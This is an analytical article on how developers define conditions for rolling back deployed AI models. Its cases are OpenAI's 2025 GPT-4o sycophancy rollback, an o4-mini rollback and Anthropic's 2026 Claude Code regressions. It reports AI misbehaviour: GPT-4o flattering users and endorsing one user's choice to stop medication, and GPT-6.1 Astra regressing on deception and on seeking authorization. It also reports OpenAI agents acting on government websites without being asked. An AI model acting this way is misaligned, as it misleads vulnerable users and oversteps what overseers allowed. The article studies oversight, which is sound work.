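# How conditions for rolling back a deployed AI model are specified in practice

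## What a rollback is and what a rollback condition must say

Companies that run AI chatbots change them often. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shipped five major updates to one model, GPT-4o, in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Occasionally a new version turns out worse than the previous one, and the developer responds with a rollback. In a rollback, the developer returns users to an earlier version of a model, its instructions or its settings after deploying a newer one. A rollback condition, or trigger, states what someone must observe for that to happen.

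A rollback condition for an ordinary website might require the engineer on duty to start a rollback within 15 minutes if more than 2% of requests fail in any ten-minute window. Anyone with the server's records can later check whether a rollback was required and whether the engineer followed the rule. It is much less clear how to write an equivalent condition for a chatbot that has begun to flatter its users or lose track of what they asked for.

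### What changes in an update

Behind the single name on the screen are at least four things that a developer can change, and change back, separately.

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns a text into an answer. To make a new one, OpenAI starts from a base model and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses a set of reward signals to score responses the model writes, and trains the model to make the higher-scoring kinds more likely. Engineers test many small adjustments to this procedure one by one and then combine them into a single updated model. Rolling back a snapshot therefore removes all of its adjustments, even if only one of them did the damage. Bundling adjustments this way is nearly the opposite of what Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's workbook for engineers who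 keep services running, recommends, which is to ship small, self-contained changes because they are easier to roll back.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. OpenAI used a system prompt update in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Default settings are a third layer, and the most important is how long a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI accidentally lowered one such setting for GPT-5.2 on 10 January 2026 and restored it on 4 February. The last layer is the serving software, which stores the conversation, selects how much of it to pass to the model and sends back the reply.

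Three of these layers went wrong in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of complaints to a lower default for reasoning effort (shipped on 4 March, reverted on 7 April), a bug in the serving software that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning (shipped on 26 March, fixed on 10 April) and a system prompt instruction to keep answers short (shipped on 16 April, reverted on 20 April). None of the three changed the model's weights (its parameters), as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out, so a rollback condition that covered only new snapshots would have missed them all.

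### Rollbacks and other kinds of withdrawal

Developers take AI products away from users, or keep them back, in several other ways that are easy to confuse with a rollback.

- Rollback: on 6 June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it, and went back to the earlier one.
- Forward fix: the developer leaves the new version in place and repairs it with a still newer one. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut down on teasers in its answers, of the "You'll never believe…" sort.
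- Pause: the developer switches a model off and brings it back later. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with a US export control order, as it explained in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). By 1 July it had restored access to Fable 5, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
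- Removal of a feature: the model stays and one function goes. Meta dropped a tool for generating images from public Instagram accounts in July 2026, in the same week that it launched it, as reported by Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.
- Retirement, or deprecation: the developer withdraws an older model on a date announced beforehand. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI gave users of its o3 model 90 days' notice that it would leave ChatGPT.
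- Blocked launch: the new version never reaches the public. In September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because, in words that stand in the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, it "didn't quite meet the bar".

A single incident can involve both rollbacks and forward fixes. In Claude Code, Anthropic rolled back the effort setting and the prompt line but fixed the serving bug by correcting the code. The choice matters to users because a forward fix has to wait until engineers find the fault. Google's engineers warn that patching a broken release during an outage will almost certainly prolong the harm, so they want a known good version to return to.

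The test that blocked the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra closely resembles a rollback condition. Pearl (2026), drawing on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, writes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model had regressed in two areas, deception and failing to seek authorization. The same findings could in principle justify withdrawing a model that was already released. But a test that a version must pass before release is a launch gate, and it relies on different evidence. The gates OpenAI described in May 2025 were tests on fixed sets of questions, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety evaluations and a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. Nearly all of this happens before ordinary users have used the model.

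The default also differs. If a pre-deployment gate gives an unclear result, the developer can keep the old version running, and the public notices nothing. After deployment, the new version keeps running until somebody acts, so users continue to encounter the fault while staff argue about an unclear result.

A developer needs a rollback condition even if its launch gates are good. After rolling back an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when these "aren't perfectly quantifiable", and acknowledged in the same post that its evaluations would not catch everything. The commitment covers only launches and sets no terms for withdrawing a version that passes the gate and then goes wrong. The distinction between blocking a launch and rolling back is somewhat less clear in a gradual rollout, where the developer gives a new version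 to a small share of users and widens access in steps. If the version does badly at 5% of users, the developer both withholds it from everyone else and withdraws it from those who have it.

### Why behaviour is harder to specify than a crash

A behavioural regression is a change for the worse in how a model acts, such as more flattery or more forgetfulness, even if its test scores hold up. A plain breakdown is easier to measure, because a failed request leaves an error code that a program can count, and a slow response leaves a time in milliseconds. When some GPT-6 conversations failed for paying ChatGPT users on 23 November 2026, OpenAI posted at 10:50 that it was investigating and at 10:58 that it had identified the cause, according to its log, *Elevated errors with GPT-6 conversations on paid ChatGPT plans* (2026). Google concedes that people can disagree about whether a request that takes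 10% longer is a problem, but once they agree on a limit, measuring the response time is enough to tell whether it has been exceeded.

A person or another model has to read a conversation to judge whether it contains flattery, because server logs don't record it. The measure is prevalence, the share of conversations in which the behaviour occurs. Judges may disagree, so any estimate of prevalence depends on what they counted as flattery. User ratings are a poor substitute. OpenAI found that its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favour the more agreeable answer, so ratings that should reveal the problem may instead make a flattering model look better.

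Faults are also hard to detect because people complain about chatbots all the time, whatever the version. Anthropic began looking into the Claude Code reports in early March, but at first could not tell them from the normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the faults. Each of the three changes affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. The first reversal came 34 days after the first change. Comparing this with OpenAI's eight minutes is slightly unfair, because the eight minutes run only from the public notice to the diagnosis, but the gap would still be large if both were measured the same way.

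Part of those 34 days went to a disagreement over whether the change was worthwhile. Anthropic knew it had lowered the reasoning effort. In its tests, the lower setting reduced intelligence slightly and waiting time considerably, which seemed a fair exchange until enough customers objected. The company later called it "the wrong tradeoff". Unlike a crash, which nobody wants, a faster but slightly less intelligent assistant may suit many people. Whether such a change is a regression depends on what one values, so a rollback condition has to specify in advance what counts as one.

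Tests can also miss a real regression. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions from the prompt line about short answers. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

### The seven parts of a rollback condition

A complete condition has seven parts. The invented rule for the website contains most of them, and the gaps in it are instructive.

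1. The measurement. In the example this is the share of requests that fail. The text must also fix whose requests count. Google works through a case in which a faulty release fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. The error rate for the whole service is then 1%, and the 2% rule does not fire unless the engineers apply it to the new version alone.

2. The baseline, meaning the version or measured level against which the developer compares the new one. The invented rule has none in so many words. It assumes that the site normally fails far less than 2% of the time. Google's engineers prefer a control group that stays on the old version at the same moment, and regard a comparison of before with after as risky, because other things change in between. For a model with frequent updates the choice of old version matters as well. If each of five updates may be one percentage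 point worse than its predecessor, the fifth can be five points worse than the starting point without ever breaking the rule.

3. The threshold, the value at which action is due. One that is too strict produces false alarms, and one that is too loose lets a bad release through. Anthropic reverted its prompt line at once on seeing the 3% drop, but its account mentions no limit fixed in advance, so a reader cannot tell whether 2% would have been enough.

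4. The observation window, the period over which the developer counts. Ten minutes is plenty for failed requests on a busy site. On a quiet night with 50 requests in the window, two failures already make 4%, so a careful rule also demands a minimum number of requests. Faults in behaviour can need far longer. The Claude Code bug arose only in sessions that had stood idle for more than an hour, and no ten-minute trial of fresh sessions could have exposed it.

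5. The decision-maker. "The engineer on duty" picks out one person at any hour of the day, which "the company" does not. A program can also do the job, if the developer has given it the authority to revert without asking.

6. The action and its deadline: which layer goes back, to which version, and by when. The 15 minutes in the example limit the engineer's response. Moving every user back may take longer, so a fuller rule would give a second time for completion. It also presupposes that the earlier version is still in running order.

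7. The requirements for re-release. The invented rule is missing these altogether. One could add that the engineers must have found the cause, and that the repaired version must keep its failures under 0.5% for a full day on a small share of traffic. For a statement without any such test, take OpenAI's pause in training its newest models in September 2026, after its agents had acted on US government websites in ways nobody had asked for. The company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted by Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. That pause concerned models in training, so it was no rollback, but the gap is the same: an outsider cannot check when confidence has arrived.

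The rule "revert if the model behaves badly" doesn't define bad behavior, which could mean flattery, forgetfulness, long-windedness or a refusal to help. It also gives no baseline, number, period, responsible person or deadline. On a service with millions of conversations, some go badly every day under any version, so the rule, read literally, would require reverting every release. In practice, people would read it as "revert when enough of us are upset", which leaves them to argue about the decision after something has gone wrong.

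The order against Fable 5 led to a dispute of that kind. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and that the company understood the order to be a response to a narrow method of bypassing the model's safeguards. Anthropic complied but disagreed that such a finding should be grounds for "recalling a commercial model", and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Its statement does not mention any limit the two sides had agreed beforehand for judging such a finding. Without one, they could agree on what the method did and still disagree on whether to withdraw the model.

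### Four questions for comparing cases

Few public accounts are detailed enough to check all seven parts. Four questions are easier to answer from the outside, and they sort the documented cases well enough:

1. Did the developer publish the condition before the launch?
2. Did the condition name something measurable?
3. Did it give a threshold and a window?
4. Did it bind a named decision-maker, whether a person or a role?

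When the answer to the first question is "no", the developer may still have had an unpublished condition in its internal procedures. OpenAI explained the o4-mini rollback in one sentence, saying that its automated monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. Detecting an increase requires comparing the present level with an earlier one, so OpenAI had a measurement and a baseline, and quite possibly a threshold too, but its public note gives no figure for any of them. In such a case, an outsider can conclude only that no condition was published. This is still a real shortcoming, because nobody outside can check whether the company kept to any limit it had set or moved it once the numbers came in.

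## The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It published two posts about this rollback, but only one sentence about its rollback of o4-mini five weeks later. The fault in the GPT-4o update was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. OpenAI reported in the shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

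### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and finished on 25 April. In its release note, it told users to expect better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the company had improved "both intelligence and personality".

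Complaints began immediately, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Fortune reported that ChatGPT enthusiastically encouraged another user who wrote of feeling like both "god" and a "prophet". Among the more worrying replies, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists one that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

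OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that the model's behaviour "wasn't meeting our expectations". Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took around 24 hours because the engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. OpenAI published its first post on the night of 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025), and a longer one on 2 May. Willison (2025), a software blogger who had found the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

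The first users got the update roughly three and a half days before the first countermeasure and about five days before the rollback was complete.

Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by Georgetown Law that the GPT-4o update had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". If he is right, the system prompt was part of the problem the Sunday patch fixed, though neither of OpenAI's posts lists it among the causes. Those posts also give no measurement from Monday morning, when users had the new snapshot with the corrected prompt, so an outsider can't tell how much of the flattery the patch removed by itself.

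### The suspected cause

The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company initially assessed that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

The change OpenAI describes most fully is an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The effect of such a signal depends on its weight relative to the others. In an invented example, a user shows the model a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 7.2 to 5.8. At equal weights the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6, and training then pushes the model towards flattery even though the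 main signal itself hasn't changed. OpenAI believes that its changes, taken together, had a similar effect, weakening the influence of the primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

User approval also influenced the choice between versions of the model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests, and tried those on some users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Picking the most popular version favours flattering ones even if training uses no ratings, so removing the thumbs signal might not have been enough.

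Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams "discovered the culprit", an excessive weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI's own wording is more guarded ("may have played a part", "likely amplifying") and seems safer to rely on, because the company describes no experiment in which it retrained the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery went away. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

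This uncertainty hardly affected the decision to revert. According to the Times, the company decided on Sunday to drop HH, and the teams met on Monday to work out what had gone wrong. Similarly, a rollback condition has to identify the bad behaviour, but the cause can be explained later.

### What the reviews examined

Before launch the update went through four kinds of review.

| Review | What OpenAI looked at | Result for this update |
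|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced model designers | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, also answers on topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
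| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related matters, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that research part of the release process. It also had not told its hands-on testers to look for flattery, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

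This is odd, because OpenAI had already published a rule against the behaviour. Its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to act, includes the instruction "don't be sycophantic". Georgetown Law reproduces a passage from it that is almost a test already, stating that the facts in an answer should not differ with how the user phrases the question. One can check this by asking each factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion attached, and counting how often the answer changes. Georgetown Law points to two public datasets for measuring sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI could have started with these tools, although they were imperfect for this purpose because a model can hold firm on facts and still overpraise an idea such as a cereal café.

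The A/B test was not a reliable check for sycophancy. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up, so a good score mainly showed that the training had worked. Daily return visits have a similar weakness, because people may well come back for praise.

The two main accounts differ on how clearly the expert testers identified the problem. OpenAI describes a vague unease. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user with over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If this account is right, people at OpenAI had noticed the fault and named it before the launch.

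OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call". Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered risks other than sycophancy. The company used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases.

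Monitoring after the launch had a similar gap, and users' screenshots exposed the problem first. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

### The four questions applied

Before the launch, OpenAI published no condition under which it would withdraw the update. The Model Spec came closest because it was public and named sycophancy, but it describes how a model should act without specifying any consequence if the model doesn't.

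OpenAI also had no measurable criterion for rolling back the model, at least for sycophancy, and no public threshold. The judgement that it "wasn't meeting our expectations" was reasonable, but it could not settle a disagreement between two people with different expectations. The two days of monitoring served as an observation window, though OpenAI does not say whether it had planned on two days or what it would have done if opinion on Sunday had been divided.

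Hill and Valentino-DeVries name Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as the person overseeing the update, but attribute the decision to revert it to "the company". Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law was still asking who was accountable for authorising the release and what performance threshold the update had to meet.

The answer to all four questions is no, as far as the public record shows. An internal rule may have existed, but it would be a little surprising for OpenAI to write so candidly about the missing evaluations and leave out a limit it had set and enforced.

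### Which version came back

OpenAI wrote only that it had returned users to "the previous GPT‑4o version". Two accounts are more specific, and they conflict.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the restored model as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a snapshot from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as a version released in late March 2025 and known internally as GG. The March version is much more likely. OpenAI's release notes list updates to GPT-4o in January and on 27 March 2025, so a November snapshot would not have been the previous version in April. According to the same notes, the March version was available to outside programmers only under the floating name chatgpt-4o-latest, with a dated name to follow "in the coming weeks". The November snapshot may have been mistaken for the previous version because it was the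 last one with a dated name before April.

The choice matters because GG had the same fault, apparently in a milder form. Altman complained at the time about "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" in a post that Willison preserved, and the Times investigation counts GG among the versions he meant. Going back further would have meant losing the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding, which OpenAI wanted to keep. When the April update was new, Goedecke wrote in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that people had already been making fun of OpenAI's models for sycophancy for months.

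The rollback removed the flattery that HH added but left whatever GG already had. A condition of the form "revert if the new version flatters more than the old one" would have had the same result. To catch the rest, OpenAI would also have needed a fixed limit on flattery for every version, regardless of how much its predecessor flattered, and perhaps an older version it was willing to restore.

There is little evidence of how the restored model behaved. After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether she was a god. It offered to explore the idea "in a philosophical or metaphorical sense" and added that no evidence supports the claim that any human is a literal deity. That is an improvement on encouraging a self-declared prophet, although Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, answered "Nah". Two weeks after the rollback, Wilkins, in *AI Brown-Nosing Is Becoming a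 Huge Problem for Society*, saw little sign of a fix. He cited Giorgio Momurder, a musician who had simulated a paranoid breakdown involving coded messages from pop singers and received the reply "You are not delusional." Wilkins does not date that conversation, so it may not have involved the restored version.

Two conversations can't show how common a behavior is, since the same question can get a different answer on the next try. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, saw the need for proper tests. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), he asked whether the chatbot had really recovered and what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one before the launch. Such a test would not necessarily have prevented the episode, because someone would still have had to decide in advance which score was too high.

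Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine people were hospitalized and three died. They do not sort the cases by model version, and a crisis during a conversation does not prove that the chatbot caused it. But they describe users spiralling through the spring and summer, while HH, the version OpenAI rolled back, was available for less than a week. For most of that period the default was GG, the version OpenAI restored. OpenAI's release notes show only one further change to GPT-4o, to its instructions for generating images, before GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025.

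### The promised reforms

The post of 2 May contains a list of improvements:

- OpenAI would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block it.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process and improve its offline tests and A/B experiments generally.
- In some cases it would run an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users try a model before launch and report back.
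- Spot checks and hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- It would build stronger evaluations of whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Every item applies before a launch or on the day of one. The earlier post added plans to adjust training and system prompts, to give long-term user satisfaction more weight than quick reactions, and to let users choose among several default personalities. Those plans concern how OpenAI builds the next model. Neither post contains a promise about reverting. The closest is an acknowledgement that evaluations will sometimes lag behind what the company learns in practice, followed by "we'll keep moving quickly to fix issues". That commits OpenAI to acting quickly but doesn't specify what would trigger action.

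In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them. More evidence has emerged since then, and the overall record is mixed.

In at least one case, GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI appears to have kept its promise to block launches over behaviour. It also tests for sycophancy, and reported that flattering answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026. Its published testing has also broadened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an October update, has sections on hallucination, deceptive interactions with users and performance in cases that users had flagged. Users can also now choose a personality for the model.

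There is no mention of an alpha phase in OpenAI's release notes from May 2025 to August 2026. This is weak evidence of a broken promise, because the company had promised one only "in some cases" and could have run one without a public note.

OpenAI's release notes improved unevenly after the rollback. In August 2024 it had described a GPT-4o update as "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and explained that it did not yet know how to describe changes in behaviour in detail. A June 2025 note on voice mode was much better, with a section on known limitations that warned of occasional drops in audio quality and stray sounds resembling adverts. But the March 2026 note on teaser phrases in GPT-5.3 Instant was one sentence long and listed no limitations. An entry dated 4 February 2026 reported two reductions in GPT-5.2's thinking time on 10 January, one deliberate and one accidental. If that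 entry was the first announcement, users waited 25 days to hear of either change.

OpenAI returned to the problem of flattery on 29 October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give more concise answers and "reduce overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements. The change applies to people on the Free and Go plans and people who are not signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only in the model that takes over once they reach their message limit, and their main GPT-6 model stays as it was. The note includes nothing else that a rollback condition would need, such as a measured level of flattery before or after the update, or a reason for acting in late October instead of a month earlier.

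This was a forward fix, so we can learn little from it about how OpenAI would now decide on a rollback. GPT-6 was not necessarily worse than its predecessor, since OpenAI may have raised its standard. But eighteen months after promising to put sycophancy evaluations into its release process, OpenAI was correcting flattery in a model already in use, and it still had not published the level of sycophancy at which it would act.

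### Whether a heavier process was needed

The light process arguably worked. Users noticed the fault within hours, OpenAI took the weekend to confirm it, and by Tuesday the update was gone. Even critics such as Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, called it "a quick rollback". Formal conditions also have drawbacks. Somebody has to build the measurements, false alarms would delay useful updates, and a badly chosen threshold might restrict the company's choices. A written rule would not have shortened the 24 hours it took to move users back. At best it would have saved part of the three and a half days before the prompt patch, and OpenAI has not published the figures needed to estimate how much.

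Judged by the April update alone, the claim that OpenAI caught the problem within days is fairly persuasive. But the speed depended on the fault being ridiculous. People share screenshots of a chatbot praising soggy cereal, but hardly anyone shares one in which it agrees slightly too readily about a divorce. Georgetown Law reports experts' warnings that the April update was an obvious case and that more skilful flattery would be harder to detect. The previous version supports those warnings. Altman described it as sycophantic too, yet it was the default from 27 March until August, except for the few days when the April update replaced it. OpenAI therefore caught the sudden increase in flattery within days, but the flattery that was already there remained for a little over three months after the rollback.

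If OpenAI's own testers had described the fault before launch, it is also a stretch to say that the company caught it afterwards. The testers had no agreed weight for their opinion against a favourable A/B test. A simple rule could fix that. In May 2025 Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, proposed that if five human prompts reveal a weird change of persona, the developer should halt the rollout, with the same priority as for a safety failure. The rule is crude, because it doesn't define "weird" or say who judges, and five prompts would usually miss a regression that affects one conversation in fifty. But it settles in advance that a bad impression can outrank a good metric, a point on which OpenAI had to improvise.

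Commercial pressure continued after the rollback. In October 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, Turley declared a "Code Orange" because the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily return visits were among the figures that had made HH look like the best candidate. A team with such a target will find it easier to withdraw a popular but flattering model if it agreed on the grounds for withdrawal before the usage figures came in.

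## Other documented rollbacks and what set them off

OpenAI's next announced rollback, of an o4-mini snapshot in June 2025, began when its automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. The company had intended the snapshot to improve the length of the model's answers, and its note mentions no user complaints. Of the rollbacks that developers have publicly described, this is the clearest case of one prompted by a measured signal.

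OpenAI did not define a content flag. The term usually means a mark that an automatic classifier puts on text that may break a usage policy, for instance because it is sexual or violent. The flags could have been on users' messages or the model's answers. OpenAI also left out the figures for the increase, the period over which it counted flags, and the number of users who had the snapshot.

The missing details matter because the update changed how long the answers were. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one passage in every 100,000 words of harmless text, and the average answer grows from 200 words to 300. A million answers would then produce 3,000 false flags instead of 2,000, a 50% increase, even though the answers are no more harmful. This may not be what happened, since OpenAI didn't say whether it wanted longer or shorter answers. But a condition such as "revert if flags rise by 20%"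 would have to specify whether the developer counts flags per answer or per word.

OpenAI could catch this fault through monitoring because it already had a tool that counted it. In April, OpenAI apparently had no such tool for flattery, and users found the problem first.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Anthropic's report on Claude Code is much more detailed than OpenAI's one sentence. Different events led to the reversal of each of the three changes behind the complaints.

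Anthropic had lowered the reasoning effort deliberately. In February it released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with effort set to high, and some users found that the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March the company lowered the default to medium and explained why in a dialog box. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find by adding a startup notice and an on-screen selector, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April, after hearing from more customers, it restored the high default, and it gave the newer Opus 4.7 an even higher one at launch.

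Most of the 34 days seem to have gone to deciding what to do. The usage figures can't have helped much, because when most people keep a default, they may be content with it or may never have looked at the setting.

The caching bug was a complicated accident. When Claude works on a program, the conversation normally keeps its earlier reasoning so that it can refer back to why it made an edit. Anthropic also stores recent conversations temporarily in a cache so that the next request takes less processing. After a long enough break, the conversation drops out of the cache and the system must process all of it again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained, in a comment that InfoQ preserved, that reprocessing a session of 900,000 tokens (word fragments) could use a significant part of a user's allowance. On 26 March, Anthropic therefore shipped a change meant to delete old reasoning once,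 when a user returned to a session after more than an hour.

A change meant to save users' allowance caused the software to delete Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The software kept only the most recent block of reasoning, and if the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, it deleted even the reasoning from the current turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had acted as it did, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Every request also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

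The faulty code had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change in how the product displayed Claude's thinking, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause, about half of the 15 days the bug was live.

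Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case. Willison had 11 of them open when he read the report, had closed dozens more that week, and estimated that he spent more time in idle sessions than in fresh ones. A situation that testers rarely produce may be routine for customers, which is a reason to base test conditions on usage records instead of testers' habits.

The removal of the word limit came closest to having a measured trigger. Opus 4.7 tends to be long-winded, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100, unless the task needed more. Engineers ran broader tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time to see what each did, and found the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the word limit four days after shipping it.

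That is quick, but Anthropic ran the broader tests only because complaints about other faults had prompted an investigation. Otherwise the line might have stayed for much longer. The 3% drop is also hard to interpret without knowing the number of tasks. On a test of 500 tasks that a model passes about 70% of the time, two runs of an identical system would differ by at least three percentage points roughly three times in ten. On 5,000 tasks, that would happen about once in a thousand. Anthropic tried several lines on several tests, which makes a chance drop more likely, though the matching result for two models makes chance a less convincing explanation. Reverting was easy in any case, since it meant deleting a sentence.

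### Why the complaints looked normal

The dates help to explain why Anthropic couldn't at first tell the reports from normal variation. From 4 to 26 March, only the lower effort setting was in force. From 26 March to 7 April, users who left a session idle could also encounter the caching bug, while the others had only the lower effort setting. From 7 to 10 April, only the bug remained. None of the three changes was active between 10 April and 16 April, when the word limit was introduced. Complaints about poor answers during that gap had another cause or reflected normal variation, but they were mixed in with the rest.

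A fault can barely change the overall complaint rate even when it doubles the rate in the sessions it affects. For example, if 1% of sessions lead to a complaint in a normal week and a fault doubles that rate in 5% of sessions, the overall rate rises only to 1.05%. One popular social media post could easily change it by more. An engineer who compared sessions resumed after an hour with all others would see the doubling at once, but would first have to know or guess that this was the right way to divide them.

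Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's report does not confirm every claim in Laurenzo's audit, although the symptoms match. The files also may not represent ordinary use. Still, a program can count how many files Claude reads before its first edit, without anyone judging whether the conversation went well. That count would be a considerably better measurement for a rollback condition than the volume of complaints.

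The method also helps people who run Claude Code unattended, because they can't complain about a drop in quality in time. One commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person at the keyboard notices the drop and makes corrections, while in an automated pipeline the damage may not show up until three tasks later.

### What Anthropic promised afterwards

The April report contains no rollback condition, but its commitments come closer to one than anything OpenAI promised after GPT-4o. Anthropic would run a broad set of tests, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. More of its staff would use the exact public version. For any change that could trade intelligence for something else, Anthropic would add "soak periods, a broader eval suite, and gradual rollouts". A soak period is a period when a new version runs, usually for a limited group, before its wider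 release.

Anthropic didn't specify how long the soak would last, what steps the rollout would follow or what result would stop either, and these details determine whether such measures work. Several weeks of internal testing had already missed the problem with the word limit because the tests were too narrow. A gradual rollout helps only if someone compares users who have the change with those who don't, on a measure that the fault affects.

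The promise is also too narrow. Lowering the reasoning effort plainly traded intelligence for speed, and a cap on words might have counted as such a trade, but the caching change probably would not have. Anthropic thought that change would make sessions cheaper to resume without reducing quality, so it could have shipped it to everyone at once without breaking the promise as worded. A safer rule would cover every change to what the model receives, whatever effect the engineers expect.

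Users also had trouble verifying the reversal. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user found the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced the revert, and wrote a script to counteract them. InfoQ takes the improvement that followed as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because the script targeted five failings at once. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", not the 25-word and 100-word limits, so the two accounts would both be true if Anthropic deleted the limits but left other requests for brevity in place. Users could have checked this if Anthropic had published the prompt from before and after the revert.

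### Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

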